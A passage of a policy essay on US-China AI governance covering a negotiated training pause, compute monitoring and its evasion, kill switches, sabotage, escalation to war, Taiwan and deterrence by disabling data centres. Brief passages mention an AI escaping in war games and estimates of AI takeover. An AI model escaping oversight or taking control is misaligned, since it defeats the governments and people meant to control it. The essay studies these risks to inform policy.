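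Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe would be an additional cost. In this example, cooperation is impossible from the first day if monitoring costs more than 47m. If the loss of secrets added 75 percent to the cost, neither country could both afford the monitoring and trust the other.

### Why the response window shrinks

A pause that stops training but lets companies keep building data centres becomes harder to enforce over time. In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling every six months, so a country that resumed training after two years would have 16 times as much compute as at the start and would do its own research four times as fast. It would copy existing American advances no faster, so the time it needed to catch up would fall by only about half, from 12 months to 5.74 months.

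| Months into the pause | Response window, months | Longest average time to discovery that deters cheating, months | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The payoffs of the two options become equal at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. American models would still be as far ahead as when the pause began, so a government that tracked only that lead would miss the change.

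The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| China does as much safety research as the US | 25.5 |
| China's own research runs at 27% of the US pace instead of 13% | 8.0 |
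| China's own research runs at 42% of the US pace | 2.5 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 percent to 6.8 percent, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would have to check that China was doing the research, but the agreement would still last longer if these checks added less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

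The last two rows are the most worrying, because China's share of compute suggests a pace of about 32 percent. At that pace, the agreement would stop working between the third and eighth months, unless monitoring was cheaper than Gan assumes. Plan A's full stop is supposed to last five years.

However, Gan assumes the cheating country would use its entire AI programme, which would be very hard to hide from inspectors who knew where 98.5 percent of the chips were. The shrinking window applies mainly to a country that fools the monitoring devices in its declared data centres. A project confined to hidden chips would be much slower. Gan also assumes that a country wins by overtaking the other's paused models. In the same model, if China broke out at the start of a three-year pause and the United States did nothing until the pause ended, American companies would still finish the takeoff first.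 The breakout would succeed only if China could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

Plan A would also let dangerous techniques accumulate along with chips, because regulators would ban a technique only after a company had published it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned techniques almost at once and might have superintelligence within a week. No inspection system could give useful warning in that time.

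Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the model's payoffs, so month 18.9 is not a prediction. The reason the window shrinks, which is that compute keeps growing, is more reliable than the date. If compute stopped growing, the window in the model would stay at 12 months. A treaty that allowed a long pause would therefore work better if it limited chip production as well as chip use, or required faster detection each year.

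### Checking rules without a treaty

Under domestic-first regulation, American officials would check American companies. Auditors could demand records, and courts could punish false statements. Most of the verification methods designed for treaties would also work at home, where they would be harder to evade because a company has far fewer ways than a foreign state to deceive the US government.

Chinese officials, like anyone else, could read the American law and the court judgments. They would still have some reason for doubt, because a law that binds companies might exempt secret government projects, which neither they nor the American public could inspect.

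Washington would know much less about whether China was keeping a promise to match the rules. Beijing could give its companies an order without publishing it. Chinese courts answer to the Party, and an employee who told foreigners about a violation would risk prison. The US could find China's large data centres by satellite, but couldn't tell whether 20 or 50 percent of the chips were being used for research.

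Washington could test Chinese models for signs of faster progress than the rules allowed. But if China promised to halve its pace and didn't, its models would be only three months ahead of the agreed pace after half a year. Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones already differ by more than that, so testers could easily miss the violation. Chinese companies could also keep their best models private.

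If Washington wanted to rely on Chinese restraint, it would therefore have to negotiate inspections, even without a treaty on training. The two governments could start by opening one data centre each, and the American one could be the checkable site that IFP wants Congress to fund. This would test the equipment and give inspectors experience, but they would learn nothing about the other data centres. Extending inspections to those would require Beijing to reveal nearly as much as under a negotiated pause, while Washington would remain free to repeal its own rules.

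## How a negotiated pause could lead to war

A pause intended to prevent a dangerous race would create dangers of its own. One side might attack because it suspected the other of cheating, or because the agreement allowed force against violators. If the deal collapsed, both sides could resume training with far more compute than before. Inspections could also help each government choose targets on the other's territory.

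### Suspicion before proof

Two years into a US-China pause, American analysts could notice that a Chinese data centre draws more electricity than its declared work needs. The operator might be training a banned model, running a secret but harmless military simulation, or using a faulty meter. In Gan's model, the time to respond has by then shrunk to less than six months, in which American officials would have to find out the truth, ask Beijing to stop and, if it refused, stop the project themselves. If the operator is training a banned model, every week of checking brings it closer to success, so the officials have a reason to attack before they are sure.

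If cheating is rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 5 percent chance China is cheating, and that monitoring raises an alarm 90 percent of the time if it is and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. After one alarm, the chance that China is cheating is 32 percent. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise that to 81 percent if it also produced an alarm, or lower it to 5 percent if it didn't. A government without time for the second check would have to decide how to respond with only a 32 percent chance that China is cheating.

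Cheating on a pause may not be rare. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that three or four of his group's roughly 100 war games ended with the United States, China or both still running a small covert project after an AI had escaped and the frightened governments had shut down most data centres. The players ran out of time before they could see what would happen if the other side found out.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, compares the problem of detecting an AI takeoff with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows the other has it. But evidence of a takeoff would have to come from experts, who might disagree about whether anything dangerous was happening.

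The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines for resolving such suspicions. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't convincing, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors could therefore be inside about a week after the complaint.

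But the council has to approve an inspection unanimously, so China could block one at its own data centre. It might do so to hide a banned project or to protect an unrelated military secret, and Washington would probably assume the former. The provision is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty from If Anyone Builds It, let a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection.

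The earlier version also requires operators to switch off any data centre whose activity inspectors can't determine, and to keep it off until they can. Training can't progress while the data centre is off, so there is no need to rush to bomb it. Combined with inspections that the accused can't veto, this rule would probably do more than any other provision to keep an ambiguous alarm from leading to an attack.

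Even good inspections may not prevent a war, as Iraq showed. Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons the United Nations had banned after the Gulf War, and later could not prove it. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and did not return for four years. They then carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, said he needed months, not years, to finish. The United States invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators eventually concluded that the stockpiles no longer existed.

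The four years without inspectors probably raised the danger most, because old suspicions grew and nobody could test them. The disarmament terms also contributed, since Washington and London argued that Iraq's breaches revived an earlier UN authorisation to use force. The renewed inspections reduced the uncertainty, but the Bush administration would not wait for them to finish.

### Enforcing a pause by force

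Under MIRI's draft, any member could use force against a project if it had credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. This "protective action", as Scher and colleagues call it, could be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips, or a military strike to destroy AI hardware. Except in emergencies, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. An attacker must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons, say what would make it stop, and take no territory. The other members promise not to retaliate.

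Scher and colleagues justify these powers as self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows. They argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone and could arrive too fast for governments to wait for an attack. They also think governments that understood the danger would use force whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Putting the threat in writing makes it more credible to a potential violator and lets the treaty limit the use of force.

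The legal argument for striking a country to stop it training a model is weak. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but they disagree about what counts as imminent. Treaty members could agree to treat strikes on one another as lawful, but they can't waive the rights of a country that never joined.

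The practical problem is more serious, because a member can judge its own evidence and attack before the council reviews the decision. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, Beijing would be bound by its promise not to retaliate, but it is hard to imagine Xi keeping that promise if the attack had killed Chinese technicians.

MIRI hopes to avoid attacks on non-signatories by persuading nearly every country to join. Members would get access to supervised data centres, and poorer members would get help paying for monitoring. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members might also ban those countries' AI services, impose sanctions on them and sabotage banned research there. Researchers who moved to those countries to continue such work would risk arrest.

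The earlier draft on If Anyone Builds It compares a superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limit without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limit is so low that a country could come under suspicion for training a model that would be unremarkable today.

A war could begin if a country with many chips refused to join the treaty, perhaps because its companies profited from everyone else's restraint. The members would stop selling it chips, but the chips it already had would last for years. If sanctions and sabotage also failed, one of the members might bomb its data centres. If the United States and China had both approved the strike and the target was a weak country, it would be unlikely to start a war between them. But a strike on Russia, or on a partner of China that Beijing believed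 was innocent, could easily start a larger war.

MIRI also acknowledges that members unsure they could stop an outsider might abandon the agreement and race to develop AI. It says that if only some countries joined, they would need increasingly invasive and destabilising countermeasures.

The simplest safeguard would be to require both Washington and Beijing to approve any strike in advance. Either could then block a strike on a cheating partner or on itself. But the members would lose little, because threatening to bomb another nuclear power is not a reliable way to enforce a treaty. The two governments could still act together against smaller countries, and would have to settle their own disputes through inspections, shutdowns and sanctions.

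The withdrawal rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues add another risk. During its 12 months' notice, a departing country must hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards. No American president or Chinese leader is likely to comply. A government that wanted to leave would be tempted to prepare in secret, and the others would have a reason to strike early. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, noting that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

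Some analysts cite Iran as a precedent for using force. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. But the strikes came after a working agreement had collapsed. The 2015 nuclear deal had lengthened the time Iran needed to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the next year. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly weapons grade, and could probably have produced enough material for a bomb within about a week.

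The collapse of the Iran nuclear deal raised the risk of war. Even if it had survived, the deal might only have postponed a crisis, since its main limits on enrichment were due to expire between about 2026 and 2031. Military strikes didn't resolve the dispute either. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer confirm where the uranium was, and in 2026 the United States launched a war against Iran.

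### When the pause collapses

A pause could end even if neither country cheats. Kokotajlo's examples include a conflict over Taiwan and a new president who believes that American companies have found a safe way to build superintelligence. Under Plan A, both countries would have far more chips by then than when they signed.

Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates from the plan's figures that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times as fast. Under Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, it is only about three times as fast, so the takeoff would be longer than under that estimate but still very short.

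| Year of collapse | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of a takeoff that would have taken a year: Davidson's figures | Kokotajlo's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks | About five weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | Less than a day | About four days |

If the agreement broke down in 2033, each government would know that the other might finish an AI takeoff within weeks. Neither could be sure the other had not already started. Both would then have a reason to start immediately, and the one that expected to lose the race would have a reason to attack.

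The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was much less dangerous than the collapse of an AI pause could be. Astral Codex Ten notes that Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine, and that the treaty expired in 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The collapse left each side less certain about the other's forces and removed the legal limits on them, which probably raised the long-term risk. But it gave neither side a reason to attack immediately. Each still had submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, and a few hundred extra warheads would not have changed that. A country that fell weeks behind in an AI takeoff might have no such protection.

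### Data centres that a rival can destroy

Plan A would let each country destroy the data centres that the other has built since signing. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and recommends using both. The first is a kill switch that would stop each country's chips from working unless they received regular codes from the other country. The second is to build the new data centres within the rival's reach, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's data centres, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips before they could be captured.

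Kokotajlo wants a negotiated pause to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp". If China had to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia to enforce it, the United States would probably fire back. Switching off chips or seizing a building in Mongolia would do enormous economic damage but kill far fewer people.

The arrangement also avoids one classic reason for striking first. Nuclear crises are most dangerous when a surprise attack could destroy the victim's means of retaliation. If the United States seized the Chinese data centres in Canada, Beijing could still withhold its codes or send troops into Mongolia, so Washington would gain no protection by moving first.

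But Davidson argues in the Forethought piece that the threat of retaliation would deter the country punishing a violation rather than the one committing it. Nuclear weapons discourage an attack because the victim will retaliate. Under Plan A, though, if the United States began a banned takeoff, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own in return.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a government that lets its rival's breakout succeed gets −20 if the rival keeps control of its AI and −100 if it doesn't. If the government would lose 10 points by destroying both countries' data centres, it should always do that rather than let a breakout succeed. If most of its economy ran on AI and it would lose 40 points, it should do so only if it thought the rival had more than a 25 percent chance of losing control. Since Plan A is meant to produce very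 rapid growth, the threat to destroy data centres would become less credible every year. Davidson thinks governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop a violator from rebuilding quickly, which would make the loss much larger.

Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centres would have a huge cost. He wants the cost to be high enough that nobody would do it over a tariff, but not so high that a country could get away with something truly threatening. He also admits that a president might decide the other governments were bluffing and proceed to superintelligence. Those governments might let it happen if they thought it would probably turn out well.

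A violator would still gain by preparing in secret. Davidson describes a country that disables its kill switches, copies its models to a safe place and sends troops to guard its data centres. The other side might then have only hours to respond. He suggests keeping each country's military far from its own data centres. He also raises the possibility of letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat of retaliation more credible, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before any official had looked at the evidence.

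A government might also destroy data centres for reasons unrelated to the treaty. By 2040, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute under Plan A and China 20 percent. Both would also keep some chips in storage, safe from destruction, and if only those survived, the American share would be 80 percent and the Chinese share 8 percent. A president who expected the deal to fail might prefer having 10 times China's compute to having less than twice as much. The critique of the AI Futures Project's plan describes the reverse case, in which China would suffer less if both sides lost their AI chips because its economy depends less on them.

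The kill switches could cause accidents too. If chips stopped whenever a code failed to arrive, a broken cable could look like an attack. Monthly codes would leave time to repair the cable, but after a few years of growth a takeoff might take less than a month. The codes would then have to arrive every day or two, so even a short outage could start a crisis.

Friedman points out that countries asked to host the data centres would have interests and leverage of their own. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi quotes the objection that Canadian voters would never let China build there if the reason was that Canada is a "soft target" for the United States. Zvi thinks they might if it paid well enough. If the United States seized property in Canada without Ottawa's consent, it would be attacking an ally's territory.

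The scheme would probably make a crisis more stable in the first years of a deal, when a takeoff would still take months and governments could tolerate losing the new data centres. Later, it would give a violator more reason to move fast and its rival more reason to hesitate. Davidson's alternative, restricting chips instead of algorithms, would avoid much of this problem.

A way to punish smaller violations would also help. According to the critique, the plan offers little between verbal protest and destruction, and might amount to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A co-author of the plan at the AI Futures Project replied that even this would be a significant improvement on today, and invited readers to propose something better. Each side could, for example, use the codes to switch off a tenth of the other's chips for a week. That would hurt enough to be taken seriously, and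 both sides could undo it.

### Inspectors and targets

An inspector who visits a data centre can learn where its power comes from, how its cooling works and who guards it, which a saboteur or an air force would also want to know. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires inspectors to report only what is relevant to the agreement. But it also gives Washington and Beijing unfiltered access to what the Coalition Technical Body learns, so that each can check compliance for itself.

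In a crisis, the host government might expel the inspectors and move its chips to protect them from attack. The other government would expect to see the same steps before a breakout from the treaty, so it could respond by attacking.

Many of the targets in the 1998 bombing of Iraq belonged to the Republican Guard or to the security services that American intelligence had spied on through the inspections. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back for four years. After the 2025 strikes on Iran, Iranian officials accused the International Atomic Energy Agency of helping to prepare the way for them. The attackers had plenty of their own intelligence, so inspections may have added little, but the accusation alone gave Iran a reason to shut the inspectors out.

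Monitoring devices that reveal only whether a data centre is following the rules would give military planners much less information useful for an attack. Permanent inspectors could make an attack less likely. If Americans worked every day inside Chinese data centres, Washington would have to either risk killing them in an attack or pull them out first, and their sudden departure would warn Beijing.

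### How an agreement can slow a crisis

Most of these dangers would also exist without an agreement. The United States and China would still suspect each other of secret projects, and could still bomb data centres, but they would have fewer ways to find out whether their suspicions were true.

In 1998 American intelligence officials suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. North Korea had agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme and was still in talks with the United States. After months of negotiation, an American team visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Without those talks, the United States would have had to either live with its suspicion or act on it.

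Hotlines can prevent misunderstandings about military movements. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. In a similar call about AI, the officials who answered could explain why a data centre had suddenly changed its activity, if they knew what was happening inside it.

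Some communication practices can outlast the treaty that created or strengthened them. Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear forces. When Russia suspended the treaty, it said it would continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. An AI agreement could put its hotline and incident notices in a separate text so that they would remain in force if the limits on training collapsed.

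Delaying the use of force may be the most valuable thing an agreement offers. Scher and colleagues proposed giving governments five days to answer a complaint, half the time allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the hope that others would wait for a ruling before using force. When a breakout takes six months, a week of questions and inspections takes up little of that time and could prevent a disastrous mistake. But if compute had grown so much that a takeoff took only a week, a government that waited for the inspectors could lose before they arrived.

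## How domestic-first regulation could lead to war

Regulating at home first involves no treaty to enforce and no inspectors to expel, so the danger of war comes later, if China declines to match the American rules. If Washington had only invited China to follow, Chinese models would gain on American ones and American officials might panic. If Washington had demanded that China follow and threatened it, the president would have to carry out the threat or back down.

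### When China ignores an invitation

Suppose the United States regulates, China races ahead anyway, and the talks Kokotajlo recommends in that case fail. China might catch up within eight to 12 months if American companies had stopped completely, and much later or never if they had only slowed. As the gap closed, Washington could accept second place, lift its rules, or try to stop the Chinese programme by sabotage or force.

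Lifting the rules would be easiest, and a frightened government could do it overnight. If companies went from using 5 percent of their compute for research to using 50 percent, they would immediately have ten times as much research compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb, they would then work about three times as fast. Beijing would see the Americans suddenly speed up and might suspect that they had made a discovery. Meanwhile, the companies would be hurrying through the stage of development that the rules were meant to slow.

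The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal pause on nuclear testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a ban, without inspections or a signed agreement. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It exploded a bomb the next day and carried out dozens more tests that autumn, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks of the first Soviet test. The return to testing worsened a crisis already under way over Berlin. A few months of nuclear tests could not give either side a decisive advantage, but a few months of AI development might do so during an AI takeoff.

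A false alarm like the one over Kimi K3 could also start a panic. A country with an eight-month lead can recover from such a mistake, but one that has deliberately let its lead shrink to two months may feel it has no time to wait for further tests.

Political scientists disagree about whether slowing down makes such mistakes more likely. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which governments don't know how capable their rivals' AI is, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, American rules would prolong the dangerous period. But her argument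 also depends on transparency, and domestic rules could provide some of it by making companies publish what auditors find.

The belief that led Washington to regulate, that AI is dangerous, could also tempt it to use force. In the invented scoring used earlier, letting China finish first is worth −44 to the United States if there is a 30 percent risk that China loses control of its AI. Suppose a strike on Chinese data centres would restore a tie, worth 0, unless it led to a war as bad as losing control, worth −100. Washington would then prefer to strike if it put the chance of such a war below 44 percent. If it thought the risk of losing control was only 5 percent, that threshold would fall to 24 percent. So the more seriously a government takes the danger of AI, the greater the risk of war it might accept to stop someone else from building it. If the strike had only an even chance of working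 and the risk of losing control was 30 percent, Washington would still prefer to strike if the chance of war was below about 28 percent.

### Fighting now or bargaining later

In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that a commitment problem leads to war when power shifts too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one. Suppose the United States and China divide 100 points of influence every year for 20 years. A war would settle the division for good, but each side would lose 15 points a year as a result. Today the United States would have a 70 percent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 70 − 15 = 55 points a year to it, or 1,100 over the 20 years.

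Now suppose China is about to pass the United States in AI, and that in a year the American chance of winning a war will be 30 percent. Fighting then would be worth only 15 points a year to the United States, or 285 over the remaining 19 years, and China would have no need to offer more. To make waiting as good as fighting now, China would have to give up 815 points this year (1,100 − 285). It has only 100 to give, so Washington does better by attacking now.

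| How the balance changes | US value of fighting now | US value of fighting next year | What China must leave the US this year to avoid war |
|---|---|---|---|
| US odds fall from 70% to 30% within a year | 1,100 | 285 | 815, which is impossible |
| US odds fall by 2 points a year | 1,100 | 1,007 | 93 |
| US odds stay at 70% | 1,100 | 1,045 | 55 |

If the shift is slow, China can keep the peace by making a new offer each year. It leaves the United States 93 points in the first year and four fewer each year after that. Washington never has a good moment to attack, even though it ends up with much less than it started with. In this example, the approach works as long as the American odds of winning fall by no more than about 2.4 points a year.

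A credible promise from China would also remove the motive to fight. Suppose China offers to leave the United States 70 points a year throughout. If China keeps its word, Washington gets 1,400 points, compared with 1,100 from fighting. If China breaks it after a year, Washington gets 70 + 285 = 355. Waiting is therefore better than fighting as long as Washington is at least 71 percent confident that China will keep its promise. That is far short of complete trust, but it is still a lot of confidence to place in an unwritten understanding with no inspections, which may be all that an invitation produces. Washington would not need the promise if it could restart its own programme in time to keep the odds near 70 percent.

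The example greatly understates the damage war would do to two nuclear powers. If war took 65 points a year from each side, fighting today would be worth only 100 points in total to Washington, and China could give that much in a single year. A nuclear war would take far more than 65 points. James Fearon, who also contributed to the RAND collection, argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy all its weapons in an operation that nobody could rehearse, while the defender used decoys and moved its missiles at random. Fearon also doubts that AI could provide a perfect defence. A country that fell behind would therefore still be too dangerous to invade, so a country that expected to fall behind would have less reason to fight while it was ahead.

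But leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller points out in another of the papers collected by Kreps and colleagues. A president might attack because advisers feared that China was about to make American nuclear weapons useless, even if Fearon is right that China couldn't do that. A president might also hope that a few missiles aimed at data centres would not start a general war. Fearon's argument is much less reassuring about a limited strike that both sides might misjudge than about an invasion.

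US leaders have considered a preventive attack on China before. In July 1963 President John F. Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would tolerate or join action to stop China from getting nuclear weapons, but Nikita Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against attacking alone, and China tested its first bomb a month later. State Department studies had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power. In Powell's terms, the shift was too small to be worth a war. American officials who expect China to reach superintelligence first would find it harder to argue that the shift is small.

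### From a demand to an attack

If Washington demanded that China match its rules, it would need a penalty for refusal, and then another if the first one failed.

| Step | What Washington might do | How Beijing might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Offer to share its rules and testing methods | Adopt similar rules under a Chinese name, or do nothing |
| Public demand | Set a deadline | Refuse, to avoid appearing to give in |
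| Sanctions | Ban Chinese AI services and penalise the companies and their banks | Restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics |
| Chip embargo | Stop sales of chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute, and press allies to do the same | Spend more on its own chips, and put pressure on Taiwan |
| Cyber operations | Corrupt training runs or interfere with cooling systems | Do the same to American data centres |
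| Physical sabotage | Damage power supplies or chip factories | Retaliate in kind and put its forces on alert |
| Military strike | Destroy data centres with missiles | Attack American bases, ships or data centres |

Parts of this are already happening. The United States has chip controls in place, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that all three leading American developers have joined the White House in accusing China over distillation. A president who wanted to punish China for ignoring American safety rules could also use that accusation to justify sanctions. Beijing would then have more reason to see the safety rules as part of a trade war.

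Most trade disputes stop well short of violence. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, and Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Within three weeks the two sides had met and suspended both measures. Each side could badly hurt the other's industries and could easily reverse its own measures.

Embargoes are more dangerous when the target thinks it is running out of time. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off oil to Japan in response to its expansion in Asia. Japan had bought about 80 percent of its oil from America and had enough in reserve for perhaps two years. Its leaders concluded that they would grow weaker every month, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December. China is far less dependent on American chips than Japan was on American oil, and it makes its own. But a complete chip embargo during an AI takeoff could lead Chinese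 leaders to the same conclusion, with less time to act.

Cyber operations look safer because the victim may not know it was attacked. Sabotage could pass for one of the failures that often interrupt large training runs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, most of them caused by hardware faults. But after a public American threat, Chinese engineers would have reason to suspect sabotage whenever hardware failed, and Beijing might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

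American data centres are also poorly defended against sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the US government might run such a programme, warns that frontier research in American companies is vulnerable to sabotage, particularly by China. The United States also has several times as much compute to lose as China. A president who began sabotaging Chinese projects before American companies had improved their security might slow American AI more than Chinese AI.

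### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for a dispute over AI to turn into a war, because the United States depends on its chip factories and China claims the island. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's AI chips there. Beijing could interrupt the supply by inspecting or turning back ships, without firing at an American target. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so turning back fuel ships could also interrupt the steady supply of electricity that chip factories need.

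China could slow American AI considerably by blockading Taiwan. In Gan's model, if the supply of new chips stopped entirely, American companies would have a quarter of the compute they otherwise would after a year, and their research would run at half the speed. Factories in South Korea and the United States would make up part of the loss. Chips already in American data centres would keep working, so a blockade could not stop a takeoff that was nearly complete. To prevent American dominance this way, China would have to act early, perhaps before anyone could tell whether superintelligence was close.

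American chip controls also reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip production stopped. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer until US rules ended the trade in 2020. China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan, but it would lose less if it already couldn't get the most advanced ones. Stopping production would be enough to hurt the United States. China would gain little by capturing the factories, since they depend on foreign parts and engineers, and their owners can reportedly disable the most important machines remotely.

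A dispute about AI could change the timing of any Chinese move against Taiwan, or lead each government to misread the other's actions around the island. For example, a Chinese naval exercise planned for other reasons might look like an answer to an American embargo. Xi would not necessarily risk a war over Taiwan because of AI, though. A blockade would do enormous damage to China's own economy and could bring in the American navy, and his main reasons for wanting Taiwan have nothing to do with chips.

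According to Hamamoto, the AI policy commentator Séb Krier complained that *AI 2040* pays too little attention to Taiwan. The complaint applies at least as much to proposals to press China to match American rules. Inviting China to match them leaves the situation around Taiwan unchanged, but an embargo gives Beijing another reason to act there. Washington would need to think about how to protect the island before imposing one.

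### Plan B

The AI Futures Project's Plan B is an example of where a policy of pressure could lead. As Marsh describes it, the US government builds a lead of at least a year, then uses that time to do alignment research with AI. The government works with projects that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, such as Chinese ones.

In the version written for *AI 2040*, the president announces a US-led coalition. Countries that join get access to frontier AI and a share of its benefits, and countries that don't "will become our adversaries". The government merges the staff, chips and algorithms of the leading American companies into one project under the president's control. Other countries get no satisfactory answer when they ask how they can check that the United States is following its own rules. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to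 choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the negotiations in this scenario fail because Washington won't let China verify American compliance. A demand based on domestic rules would have the same problem, because no Chinese official would inspect American companies.

The project's own estimates suggest that sabotage gains very little. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's six authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto gives the figures:

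| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance that AI doesn't take over | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation without sabotage (C+) | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% |
| Sabotage (B) | 2 years with cyberattacks only, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% |
| Negotiated slowdown (A) | 6 years | 72% | 42% |

Lifland estimates that, compared with regulating at home and leaving China alone, sabotage adds six to 18 months and lowers the risk of an AI takeover by five percentage points. It doesn't improve the chance of a great future, presumably because war and the concentration of power in one project cancel out the gain. Lifland is not confident in the exact numbers, and a five-point difference is too small to rely on much, but a plan that involves attacking a nuclear power should offer a much larger benefit.

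Keeping a rival behind would take repeated attacks, and the total risk of war would grow with each one. In an invented example, if each attack had a 3 percent chance of starting a war and the United States carried out one every three months, the chance of war over three years would be about 31 percent. An attack that China never noticed would be safer than one that destroyed a building, but China would probably notice more of them over time.

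Marsh concludes that sabotage gains much less time than a deal and "plausibly leads to WW3". Most staff at the AI Futures Project, for which Marsh wrote as a guest, tentatively agreed. Nobody involved considers doing nothing safe either. Marsh thinks that if American companies raced ahead, the risk of China panicking and starting a war would not be massively smaller than under Plan B, and might not be smaller at all.

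One argument for preparing sabotage is that China might agree to a deal sooner if it expected to do badly without one. Marsh takes this seriously but worries that a United States that felt able to cripple Chinese AI would have less need of a deal itself. *AI 2040* also warns that Plan B could easily turn into sabotage without any of the planned slowdown at home. The United States would then run all the risks of a race and would also have started a conflict with China.

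### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if one country made an aggressive bid for control over AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Because every government would know this, none would make the attempt. The three think this deterrent already exists, because data centres are easy to damage.

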